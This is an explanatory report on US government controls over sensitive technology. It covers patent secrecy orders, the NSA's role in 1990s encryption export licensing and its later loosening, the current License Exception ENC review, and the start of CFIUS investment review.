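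But private inventors are not always such a small minority. In fiscal 2016 they received 49 of the 121 new orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Released inventions are a poor guide to the rest, because agencies tend to release what no longer matters. Compensation claims also leave out the loss to other inventors who might have built on a published idea. The federation lists two economic studies relevant to this wider loss: Daniel Gross's *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), on the programme in the Second World War, and *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and co-authors.

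The harder objection to answer is that nobody outside the agencies can check how they decide what to keep secret. In September 1970 the Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order on the patent application for them lasted until February 1975. In the 1970s Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, tried to avoid research that might trouble the NSA, but according to Stanford Magazine, its staff would not tell him which areas those were.

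In April 2012 the Patent Office sought comments on an economic-security standard that would have made checking even harder. Foreign competitors can learn something from almost any valuable patent, so an official could have argued for withholding a great many inventions.

Inventors can only guess what will trigger a secrecy order. Jim Geer, who owned a small software company, applied in 2000 for a patent on a way to track stealth aircraft and received a secrecy order. The government refused his request for $5.6 million, but he eventually persuaded the Air Force to lift the order and got his patent in 2011. When he applied in 2016 for a patent on tracking drones near airports, he left out the word "stealth", hoping the Air Force would not intervene again.

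## How encryption export licences let the NSA shape products

In the early 1990s, companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad often met the NSA while they were still writing the software, whereas inventors usually meet the defence agencies after finishing a design. The NSA's opinion largely decided whether the companies could export their software, and many weakened their products to get approval, then sold the weakened versions at home as well.

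### Why encryption counted as a munition

In the years after the Second World War, governments were almost the only buyers of serious encryption equipment. The United States put all of it on the Munitions List, whatever its purpose, and most of it stayed there long after banks and computer makers began to need it. Two export lawyers, Altman and McGlone, explain in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that the list's Category XIII covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

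Officials at first tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength, as one might separate artillery from hunting rifles by calibre. Diffie and Landau point out that this failed because a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress requested, identified two purposes of the controls. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, where it would make the NSA's eavesdropping harder. The second was to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Exporters had to describe their products in detail, so the NSA could learn how the encryption worked even if it had no objection to the sale.

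From 1983 the government gradually relaxed the rules. By 1996 it had exempted nine kinds of product from State Department control, including cash machines and software that used encryption only to check passwords or detect tampering. The exemptions depended on the encryption's purpose, but Altman and McGlone report that the NSA usually asked about its strength too, since unusually strong encryption in a simple device might have another use.

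### From application to licence

Suppose the Ohio engineer has avoided a secrecy order and in 1995 wants to sell her encryption chip to a German manufacturer. She must first register with the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls. Even before she ships a chip, carrying a disk of controlled software abroad could count as an export, and so could explaining the technology to a colleague in Ohio who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident.

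Her next step would probably be to talk to the NSA. The agency offered to discuss designs early and to sign nondisclosure agreements, but it generally would not promise a licence for a product that did not exist yet. The National Research Council thought this reasonable, because the strength of encryption depends on how engineers build it. But the engineer still had to pay for development before she knew whether she could export the product.

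She could then apply to the State Department for a licence to ship the chip to a named customer for a stated use. According to Altman and McGlone, the department relied "almost entirely" on the NSA to decide what needed a licence and who should get one. The department could still block a sale that the NSA accepted. When an American bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

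If the department approved the sale, the engineer had to write its restrictions on use and resale into her contract with the customer. If it refused, she might never learn why, because the reasons could be classified, and she could not appeal to an independent body.

She could also ask for a commodity jurisdiction ruling, in which the State Department decided whether a product belonged on its own list or on the Commerce Control List, which came under the Export Administration Regulations. A State Department letter to Phil Karn, an engineer who had asked for such a ruling, explains that the procedure was open to exporters who doubted that the Munitions List covered their product, or who wanted the department to move it. The National Research Council set out what an exporter gained from a move:

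| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Usually a licence for each customer or sales arrangement | Usually one review of the product |
| Deadline | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Broad, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a banned country |
| Foreign availability | State may ignore it | Commerce must consider it |
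| Court review of licensing decisions | None | Available |

Even a favourable ruling usually covered only the compiled program, which runs on a computer but is hard to alter. The source code, which programmers can read and edit, generally stayed on the Munitions List. The procedure was also little help to someone with a cipher but no product. Daniel Bernstein waited seven weeks for a ruling on his program Snuffle 5.0. In August 1992 the State Department (1992) kept control of it, noting that it was a stand-alone algorithm and not part of a finished software product. Bernstein later sued over the export rules.

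### The 40-bit arrangement of 1992

American allies loosened their controls after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to free the export of any commercially available encryption program. On 17 July 1992 the Bush administration reached a compromise with the Software Publishers Association, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). Mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's export rules if it used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys no longer than 40 bits. Industry officials could also meet the NSA twice a year to ask for further loosening.

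Both ciphers belonged to RSA Data Security, a California company. Lotus, a software company, had sponsored one of them, RC2, in the 1980s because it wanted a cipher it could export. RC2's designer, Ron Rivest, had made changes that the NSA suggested.

Besides limiting the length of the key, the conditions barred software from letting users alter the cipher, lengthen the key, or run the same data through both ciphers. When two computers used public-key encryption to agree on a key, the numbers it used could be at most 512 bits long. To prove that the product worked as described, the company encrypted a sample text with a key from the State Department and sent back the result.

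The department published these conditions in its newsletter, *Defense Trade News*. They did not appear in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, so officials could change them without asking for public comment.

Mass-market encryption software that met the conditions qualified for a review of seven working days, and other mass-market encryption software qualified for a review of 15 working days. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) sets out both periods, which the Commerce Department applied when it took over export controls on commercial encryption at the end of that year. The 15-day review was in use by March 1994, when Karn addressed a request for one to both the State Department and an NSA post-office box in Annapolis Junction, Maryland. Under the Commerce rules, exporters had to send a copy of their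 15-day requests to the same box, but the instructions no longer identified it as the NSA's.

Companies now had a strong incentive to choose 40-bit keys, since an export licence for a stronger product might be delayed indefinitely and then refused. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the figure and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

### What 40 and 56 bits meant in hours

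A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. If the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys one at a time and will find the right one, on average, after trying half of them.

The main alternative was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard since 1977, which had 56-bit keys. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, 65,536 (2^16) times as many as a 40-bit key.

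In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French computing institute INRIA took up a public challenge to decrypt an order sent to Netscape's online shop with a made-up name and address. The browser had encrypted the order with 40-bit RC4. Doligez found the key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to search slightly more than half the possible keys. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also did it in eight days, with one graphics computer that cost $83,000.

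The student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, trying all 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys would take about 1.3 million seconds, or 368 hours. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so trying them all would take about 2,750 years. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 and tested roughly 90 billion keys a second.

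| Machine | All 40-bit keys | All 56-bit keys |
|---|---|---|
| MIT student's computer, 1996 | 368 hours | 2,750 years |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine, 1998 | 12 seconds | 222 hours |

The times for the other cipher in each row are rough, because a computer does not test RC4 and DES keys at the same speed. Even so, a 40-bit key could not protect a company's long-term plans or personnel files. Diffie and Landau estimate that in 1992 an ordinary personal computer could have broken one in about a month.

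They also explain why the NSA might have been reluctant to concede even that much. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. An agency can spend 12 seconds on one suspect's email, but not on every message that passes through a cable. They argue that if even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, it would have been a formidable obstacle to signals intelligence.

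### Selling one version everywhere

Netscape could legally sell Americans encryption of any strength, and the boxed version of its browser offered 128-bit keys. The version on its website had only 40-bit keys because people abroad could download it. Far more Americans used the weaker browser because downloading was more convenient than buying the box. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Its American customers could install a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not.

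Writing a second version with longer keys was fairly cheap, but manufacturing, marketing and supporting two products that had to work with each other cost more. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so a version for the home market alone had to attract a lot of extra demand to pay for itself. Selling it would also show foreign customers that they were getting a worse product.

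The companies had an interest in blaming the government for weak products, but the FBI, which favoured restrictions, gave similar evidence. It told the council that export controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sales in the United States.

The controls also influenced how engineers organised their software. The State Department and the NSA claimed authority even over products that contained no encryption but had an interface through which users could add it, although the regulations did not mention such products. One large company was therefore reluctant to keep its encryption code separate from the rest of a program, because separate code would be easier for a skilled foreigner to replace with something stronger.

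Some developers removed features that were probably legal to export. Kerberos, a system for proving a user's identity over a network, used encryption mainly for that purpose, which export rules permitted. It also had a small optional part that kept messages secret. Most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the encryption code to be safe, so users lost the identity checks as well.

It was hard to know what officials would approve, because they followed unwritten practices. For example, they generally licensed stronger encryption for foreign banks and for American companies' offices abroad. Government contacts told one company to expect quick "rubber-stamp" approval of its request to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, but it was still waiting more than a year later.

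Suppliers lost sales to such delays even when the licence eventually arrived, because the product might be out of date by then. Some foreign customers expected a long wait and so did not approach American suppliers.

Security officials told the council that they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies said they had stopped submitting products after the NSA warned them in preliminary talks that the products would be refused. Both accounts can be true, because the NSA counted time only from the formal application, often after months of negotiating changes with the company, and did not count products abandoned during those talks as refusals. The official figures are therefore a poor measure of how restrictive the system was. Complaints were also unreliable, because several companies would criticise the process only in confidence, for fear of harming their next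 application.

### Lotus Notes and the Clipper chip

Many foreign businesses wanted keys longer than 40 bits for Lotus Notes, which they used for email and shared documents. In 1996 Lotus released an international edition with 64-bit keys. For each message, the program encrypted 24 bits of the key so that only the NSA could read them, and attached the result to the message. The NSA then had to search for only the other 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64, which takes up to 16.8 million times as long.

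This protected foreign customers much better against criminals and competitors, but no better against the American government. Some customers did not know about the arrangement. In 1997 a Swedish newspaper reported that Swedish members of parliament and civil servants were using the product.

The government had already tried to get fuller access to telephone calls, including those within the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. It was the first encrypted telephone marketed by a major corporation. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the government's response as partly an effort to prevent a mass market in telephones that police could not wiretap. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed that manufacturers instead use the Clipper chip, which had a classified NSA cipher and 80-bit keys.

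Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government planned to split a copy between two federal agencies, so that neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, the chip encrypted the call's temporary key under its permanent key and sent the result with its serial number. Police with a wiretap order could use the serial number to request both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen. Unlike the 40-bit limit, this gave the government access without making the cipher weak enough for others to break.

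Almost every written comment opposed the proposal, but the Commerce Department's standards institute adopted it in February 1994 as a voluntary standard. AT&T used the chip in its telephone, but few others adopted it. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the transmitted data and keep the encryption while preventing police access. The chip checked the data with only a 16-bit code, so a forger had at most about 65,536 possibilities to try.

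Businesses lost nothing by ignoring Clipper, and they had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the government held. But if they exceeded the 40-bit limit, they gave up easy access to foreign markets. In August 1995 the Clinton administration combined key escrow with export controls by proposing to move 64-bit software to Commerce's lighter rules if approved third parties held the keys.

### Did the controls protect intelligence?

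Defenders of the controls pointed out that a significant share of the traffic intercepted worldwide was still unencrypted. They also argued that American products dominated the world market, so restricting their export would slow the use of encryption everywhere. The National Research Council largely accepted these arguments. Its committee was well placed to judge because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances.

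Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and critics cited its survey as proof that the controls were futile. But very few foreign companies built encryption into general software such as word processors or email, and people are much more likely to use encryption that is already in a program they need. The committee also read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious flaws, including a British program that accepted a single-character key. American products were not necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs.

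The controls did not have to stop every copy to be useful, because two copies of a good program in foreign hands would not threaten national security, but 20 million might. The council thought this explained why prosecutors had investigated Philip Zimmermann, whose free email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, had spread abroad over the internet.

The benefits had limits. Major powers designed their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice, and American export rules had no effect on those. The council also noted that few Americans used encryption either, so a lack of interest in security might explain much of its rarity abroad. But the controls had also weakened the products sold to Americans, so their low use of encryption is weaker evidence of a lack of interest.

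Nobody could reliably calculate what the policy cost. Estimates of the market it affected ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions. The council also saw a risk to intelligence gathering, since foreign competitors might take over the market and would be much less willing to show the NSA their source code. Intelligence officials conceded that their access would shrink in the long run whatever the rules were. The council recommended making DES products easy to export and concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

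I find no measure in the council's study of how much intelligence the controls preserved, and a public study could hardly have given one.

### Export modes that outlived the rules

One harm from the export limits became apparent only in 2015. In the 1990s, engineers had built weak export modes into the standard software that secures web connections, so that American and foreign versions could communicate. The government dropped the key-length limits in January 2000, but many programmers never removed the modes.

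In March 2015, European and American researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. A website that still supported it answered with a 512-bit key, the longest the old export rules had allowed for exchanging keys. Because of programming errors, several browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could break the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power. Many servers used the same key until they were restarted, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

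Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK. In May another team announced Logjam, which exploited the same 512-bit limit in a different method of exchanging keys. It affected 8.4 per cent of the million most popular websites. These figures count servers that would accept the weak encryption, whether or not anyone had attacked them. An attacker also needed a position on the network, and FREAK worked only if the victim was using a faulty browser.

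## How the encryption controls were loosened, and the review that remained

Programmers, software companies and members of Congress fought the export limits on encryption throughout the 1990s. In January 2000 the government dropped its limits on key length, but it kept the power to examine many products before companies sold them abroad.

### Publishing the code

In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should build in "trap doors" for the government. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that June, and gave it away so that it would spread widely. He wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal, he explained in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over the export rules.

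PGP soon spread abroad, and the Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of breaking the munitions export rules. In November 1994 officers detained him at Dulles airport, near Washington, and questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one. Zimmermann maintained that he had not put PGP on the internet himself. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported. Because he was never charged, no court ruled on the matter, and other programmers had no more legal protection than before. Zimmermann's lawyer warned them in a message published in The Ethical Spectacle that exporting encryption software was still illegal.

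MIT Press had meanwhile printed PGP's entire source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. A buyer in another country could scan the pages and compile the code into a working program. In January 1995 the press asked the State Department to confirm that the export rules did not cover the book. It got no answer, wrote again to say that it would publish unless it heard back within ten days, and published in March. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on a reply.

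Officials had already treated encryption code in another printed book as public, while telling Phil Karn that a floppy disk of essentially the same code was a defence article. Allowing export of the PGP book would let anyone with a scanner get around the control, but banning it would mean censoring a university press.

### Moving the work abroad

The book helped an American software firm three years later. Network Associates had bought Zimmermann's company in 1997 but could not export PGP, which had 128-bit keys. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had built its own version from the specifications in the book. Network Associates had given no technical help and believed nobody had broken the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. A Dutch firm sold the Swiss version under the PGP name.

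The National Research Council had listed other routes that seemed legal. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign firm, which would then add encryption. A foreign buyer could take over an American company that had encryption products, and the government generally did not try to get them back. RSA Data Security, whose ciphers the 40-bit arrangement of 1992 had favoured, had announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund new encryption software written by Chinese scientists.

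These routes gave foreigners access to strong encryption, which made the controls look futile. But the routes were less useful to an ordinary software company, which would have had to split its engineering between two countries to sell one product.

### Counting foreign products

The industry counted foreign encryption products to show that foreign customers could already buy strong encryption elsewhere. A survey by Trusted Information Systems, which critics of the controls often cited, had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the count to 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of them used ciphers that allow longer keys than the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES).

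Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates. These ties are a reason to treat the survey with care, but it named the products in an appendix, so officials could check them. Its weakness is that the researchers found most new products through web searches and counted each product equally, regardless of how many people used it. The National Research Council had noted that Trusted Information Systems, which conducted its own survey, held physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed.

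The survey includes an example from a committee that advised the Commerce Department. By 1998 Brokat, a German company that had barely existed four years earlier, had half the European market for internet banking software. It offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, though encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The example suggests that export limits could cause American companies to lose a whole line of business, even where customers were mostly paying for something else.

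### Estimating lost sales

Most of the loss estimates came from trade bodies whose members wanted the controls lifted.

| What the estimate counted | Amount | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Known losses in 1993 | $160 million | National Computer Security Association |
| Revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion | Business Software Alliance |
| Revenue at risk in 2000, encryption products | $3–6 billion | Computer Systems Policy Project |
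| Revenue at risk in 2000, associated computer systems | $30–60 billion | Computer Systems Policy Project |
| Loss to the US economy by 2002 | $35–96 billion | Economic Strategy Institute |

*Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*, a newspaper brief that DRG (1996) forwarded to a mailing list, reports that thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, sponsored the Computer Systems Policy Project's study. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports that the Economic Strategy Institute's study was, according to its main author, the first systematic calculation from outside the industry. The study included indirect losses, such as those of companies that avoided cheaper computer networks because they did not trust the security.

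The estimates differ so much partly because nobody could define a lost sale. The National Research Council described an American company that bids for a foreign contract and loses to a local rival. The customer may have wanted longer keys or a lower price, and doesn't have to say which. If the product is a word processor with an encryption feature, an analyst must also decide whether to count the price of the whole program or only the small part that encryption contributes. The Computer Systems Policy Project's two figures differ by a factor of ten because of that decision.

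The institute also estimated that a system of spare keys for the government would cost another $44 billion over five years. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, compared this with a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $200 million to $2 billion a year, or at most $10 billion over the same period.

### Coalitions and bills

More than 100 companies and organisations launched Americans for Computer Privacy on 4 March 1998. Its members included the National Rifle Association and the Law Enforcement Alliance of America as well as Microsoft and America Online, so opponents could not easily dismiss it as a software lobby. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a founding member, argued in CCIA (1998) that controls by one country alone would not work. InternetNews' *Ad Campaign Launched To Fight Encryption Limits* reported that the coalition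 also paid for television and web advertisements to win public support.

Senator Conrad Burns's PRO-CODE bill of 1997 would have banned any requirement to give the government access to encryption keys. It would also have let companies export first and then take up to 30 days to give the Commerce Department the information it demanded before a sale at the time. The bill failed.

Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, originally meant to relax the export controls, got further. But in 1997 the House committees on national security and intelligence rewrote it to keep or tighten the controls. FBI Director Louis Freeh had just told the Senate that manufacturers should have to build police access into encryption sold within the United States, and the intelligence committee approved a similar provision. The full House never voted on the bill.

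Goodlatte tried again in 1999 and gathered 257 co-sponsors, well over half the House. Five committees passed five versions, some of them contradictory, and sent them to the Rules Committee on 23 July. In the Senate, a sponsor of the PROTECT Act told a hearing that it would let companies export strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. The Commerce Committee approved that bill in June. Neither bill became law, but the White House could see from them how much support it had lost.

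### What the National Research Council recommended

The National Research Council published its study on 30 May 1996. It recommended that Congress leave all encryption legal within the United States and debate the policy in the open. It also recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated".

The National Research Council wanted products with 56-bit DES to become easy to export immediately, and the key-length limit to rise as computers improved. In return, a company would give the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under a nondisclosure agreement. The council argued that disclosure would not weaken a well-designed product, because its security should depend on the user's secret key and not on a secret design.

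The council expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only a very well-funded organisation could afford to search all its keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation did so two years later on a modest budget. The advice to raise the limit regularly was sound, but even a careful committee with access to classified information misjudged how soon that would be necessary.

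### Why companies resisted key recovery

Later in 1996, the Clinton administration adopted the 56-bit figure, but only for companies that committed to key recovery. The council had advised the government to experiment with key recovery but not to promote it aggressively.

In a key recovery system, someone other than the user keeps a spare key that can decrypt the data. The key holder could be an outside company or, in some cases, a department of the user's own organisation, and must give the key to police or intelligence officials who have legal authority to ask for it. The government had called earlier versions "key escrow" but changed the name after the Clipper chip led people to associate escrow with keys held by the government.

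Businesses wanted spare keys for stored files, since an employee might lose a key or leave the company. They had much less use for spare keys to messages in transit, because a sender who still has the original can send it again. Police and intelligence agencies wanted access to both.

Companies also doubted that foreign customers would buy a product whose keys the American government could obtain. Their foreign rivals did not have to provide such access. The European Commission expressed strong reservations about compulsory key recovery in October 1997, and guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that year neither endorsed nor rejected it. The Commerce Department's advisory committee found that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that every American encryption product had a back door. One real example was the international edition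 of Lotus Notes, which encrypted part of each key for the NSA.

Security specialists had a more basic objection, that a store of spare keys gives thieves a second target however strong the cipher is. A group of cryptographers and computer scientists warned in 1998 that key recovery "introduces a new and vulnerable path" to people's data, and that building it on the scale police wanted would be expensive.

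Some companies developed key recovery products, and a group of them formed the Key Recovery Alliance in 1996 to find out what was keeping such products from selling. Several of its members later joined Americans for Computer Privacy. These companies were willing to sell key recovery to customers who asked for it, but did not want the government to decide who held the keys.

### The rules from 1996 to 2000

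An executive order of 15 November 1996 moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and detailed regulations followed on 30 December. The move helped exporters less than they might have expected. Commerce normally had to consider whether a comparable product was available abroad, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the new rules exempted encryption. The Justice Department also gained a vote on export policy.

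| Regulations | What companies could export | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | Key recovery products of any key length, and other products with keys up to 56 bits | One-time review. For 56-bit products, a commitment to develop key recovery within two years |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products without key recovery, and stronger ones to American subsidiaries, insurers, health companies and some online merchants | One-time review |
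| January 2000 | Products of any key length to non-government users, and retail products to governments as well | Technical review, and reports after export for many products |
| October 2000 | Products of any key length to all users in the European Union and eight other countries | Review request, but generally no wait for the result |

Even the most generous of these rules excluded seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism.

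The 1996 bargain gave the government strong leverage over companies that accepted it, because Commerce issued the 56-bit export licences for six months at a time and would not renew one if the company fell behind with its key recovery product. But in the spring of 1998 Commerce Secretary William Daley called the policy's implementation a failure, and in September the administration announced it would drop the key recovery commitment for 56-bit products.

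The Clinton administration announced the end of key-length limits on 16 September 1999. Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft regulations, and the final version added an exemption for source code that programmers published without charging royalties. In October 2000 the Commerce Department extended the exemption to free programs compiled from such code, according to the Federal Register (2000). After emailing the department a notice, a programmer could now give away software much as Zimmermann had.

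### Why the government gave way

Court rulings explain only part of the change. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the announcement, but other judges had sided with the government. The cases were also mainly about source code, while companies wanted to sell finished products. The ruling better explains the exemption for published source code, although privacy groups had also demanded that exemption.

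Foreign availability also does not explain the timing well. CSPRI, the university institute behind the 1999 survey, says in *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that its work "arguably" led to changes in the controls. But the number of foreign products had grown by only 23 per cent since December 1997, and officials had heard the argument about foreign availability since 1993. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's demonstration in July 1998 may have mattered more to the first concession. If a small campaign group could break a 56-bit key, the NSA presumably could too, so allowing such exports two months later probably did it little harm. That reasoning does not apply to the 128-bit keys that the government allowed in 2000.

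Commercial pressure best explains why the administration loosened the limits when it did. The White House, which still opposed the SAFE bill, announced the change eight weeks after the bill went to the Rules Committee with 257 co-sponsors. By changing the rules itself, the administration could satisfy the companies and keep the power to change them back, which is why some privacy groups kept asking for legislation. Congress had not forced the change, however, because the five committees had not yet agreed on a text.

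The security agencies also kept much of what they had asked for. The NSA had opposed any law that did not require companies to tell the government what encryption they exported and to whom. BXA's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists three principles behind the new policy: a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. In the month of the announcement, President Clinton also asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help police deal with encryption. The agencies seem to have decided that they could accept strong encryption if they knew how it worked and where it went.

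On a more favourable view, the controls had served their purpose by then, by giving the agencies a useful decade. The National Research Council had similarly recommended keeping some controls to "buy time" while the agencies adjusted. It had also found that the controls slowed the spread of encryption, so the delay was probably real. Whether it was useful depends on what the NSA learned from the traffic it could still read, which remains secret. But the administration also wanted to make key recovery the world standard, and it spent much of the period trying and failing to do so.

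### The 30-day review

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, now runs the technical review. Companies use the review to qualify for License Exception ENC, a standing permission to export encryption without a licence for each sale. The details below come from the BIS regulation *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, as it stood in February 2025.

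Suppose the Ohio engineer wants to sell her encryption chip to foreign manufacturers today. Chips that are not mass-market products still need a review. She files a classification request through the bureau's online system, with a technical questionnaire about the chip's encryption. Her request also goes to the "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at 9800 Savage Road, Fort Meade, Maryland. That is the address of the NSA's headquarters, though the regulation does not name the agency.

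She can ship to her German customer as soon as she has filed, because Germany is on a list of mostly allied countries. For a customer in Brazil, she must wait 30 days from the date the system registers her complete request, and can then ship unless the bureau has told her the chip is ineligible. The State Department's old licensing system had no deadline, so an exporter who heard nothing could not ship.

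The wait can last longer than 30 days because the bureau can put a request on hold to get more information or "for any other reason necessary to ensure an accurate classification", and days on hold do not count. It can also ask technical questions after the 30 days. The engineer then has 14 days to answer, or up to 28 if she asks for an extension in time. If she does not answer, the bureau can suspend or revoke her permission to use the exception for that chip.

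Once a product has cleared review, the company can patch it, rename it or release a new version without another review. The company needs a new review if it changes the cipher or another feature that affects eligibility, such as how much encrypted data the product can carry. An upgrade that only lengthens the key, which could have made the product impossible to export in the 1990s, now requires only that the company report it before shipping.

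The controls now depend more on what a product does and who will use it than on the length of its key. The strictest requirements cover equipment that runs large networks, unpublished source code, products customised for governments, and tools for breaking into computers or breaking codes. Exporters generally need a licence to sell these products to governments outside the list of favoured countries, because the exception does not cover those sales. The exception also does not cover code-breaking or network-penetration tools if the exporter has reason to know the buyer will use them on someone's system without permission.

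Companies that sell these more sensitive products must also report their sales twice a year, listing the quantity and each direct customer's name and address. They do not have to report free, anonymous downloads, sales to banks for financial operations, or exports to Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom. The engineer's chip is exempt from these reports unless it falls into one of the more sensitive categories.

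### Self-classification since 2010

Before 2010, companies with less sensitive products often had to wait as well. A BIS summary of the rules in 2008 shows that they could export immediately to most favoured countries but had to wait 30 days for many sales elsewhere. In June 2010 the bureau let companies register with it, classify less sensitive products themselves and export them at once. BIS's *What changes have been made to License Exception ENC?* describes this procedure, which no longer requires registration.

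A company that classifies its own product decides whether it falls in a category that needs review. If it doesn't, the company can start exporting and list the product in a report to the bureau and the coordinator at Fort Meade, due by 1 February the following year. For mass-market goods, companies must now report only components and some of their software, so a company selling finished consumer devices usually has nothing to report. The government therefore learns about many products only after they are on sale abroad, much as Burns had proposed in 1997.

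## How CFIUS mitigation agreements bind a company

A company that accepts terms from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may have to let officials approve its security staff, read its internal policies and inspect its offices for years, whereas an encryption exporter can usually ship a product after a single review.

### The law and its limit

In 1987 Japan's Fujitsu dropped a planned US acquisition after the American semiconductor industry and security officials opposed it. Opponents complained that the government had no legal authority to stop such an investment, according to Abdelhady's *Nippon U.S. Steel Test Presidential Power to Block Investment*. Congress granted that authority in 1988 through section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The original timetable, which was still in the 2006 U.S. Code, allowed 30 days to decide whether to investigate and 45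 days to complete an investigation.

The 1988 law did not provide for mitigation agreements. Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that CFIUS signed its early agreements under the government's general power to make contracts (*Foreign Investment in the U.S.*, 2024). The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 established CFIUS in statute and gave it explicit authority to negotiate, impose and enforce terms. In 2018 the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended CFIUS reviews to some smaller stakes and real estate deals, made certain filings mandatory and required the committee to plan how it would monitor its agreements.

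All these powers depend on a foreign person taking part in a deal that the law covers. The U.S. Code (2018) defines control as the power to decide important matters in a business, even if the investor never uses it. A stake without control in a sensitive business is covered only if it gives the investor non-public technical information, a seat or observer on the board, or a say in decisions about the business's critical technology, infrastructure or personal data. The law also covers arrangements intended to evade review. But the committee has no power over a company with only American investors, such as an American-owned developer of frontier AI models, however dangerous its technology.

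Export controls help determine which companies are subject to CFIUS review, because the statute defines critical technologies largely by the Munitions List and parts of the Commerce Control List. A change to an export list can therefore subject more investments to review.

### From filing to decision

Suppose a German manufacturer offers to buy the Ohio engineer's chip company. Unless the deal falls under the compulsory filing rules, the two sides may close it without telling CFIUS. But HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that the committee's power to call in a deal never expires. A deal that the committee has cleared normally gets a "safe harbor" from further review, so filing gives the German company some certainty.

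Most buyers face little risk that CFIUS will call in their deal for review. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of deals that nobody had filed, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. But a buyer whose deal is called in may have to sell a business it has already absorbed. A tip from the public led to one such case in 2024, and the President prohibited the deal.

The parties to a deal can start with a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. The committee may clear the deal or ask for a full notice. If the parties go straight to a notice, staff comment on a draft, and the 45-day review begins once the committee accepts the final version. The Treasury normally leads the case with another agency that knows the field.

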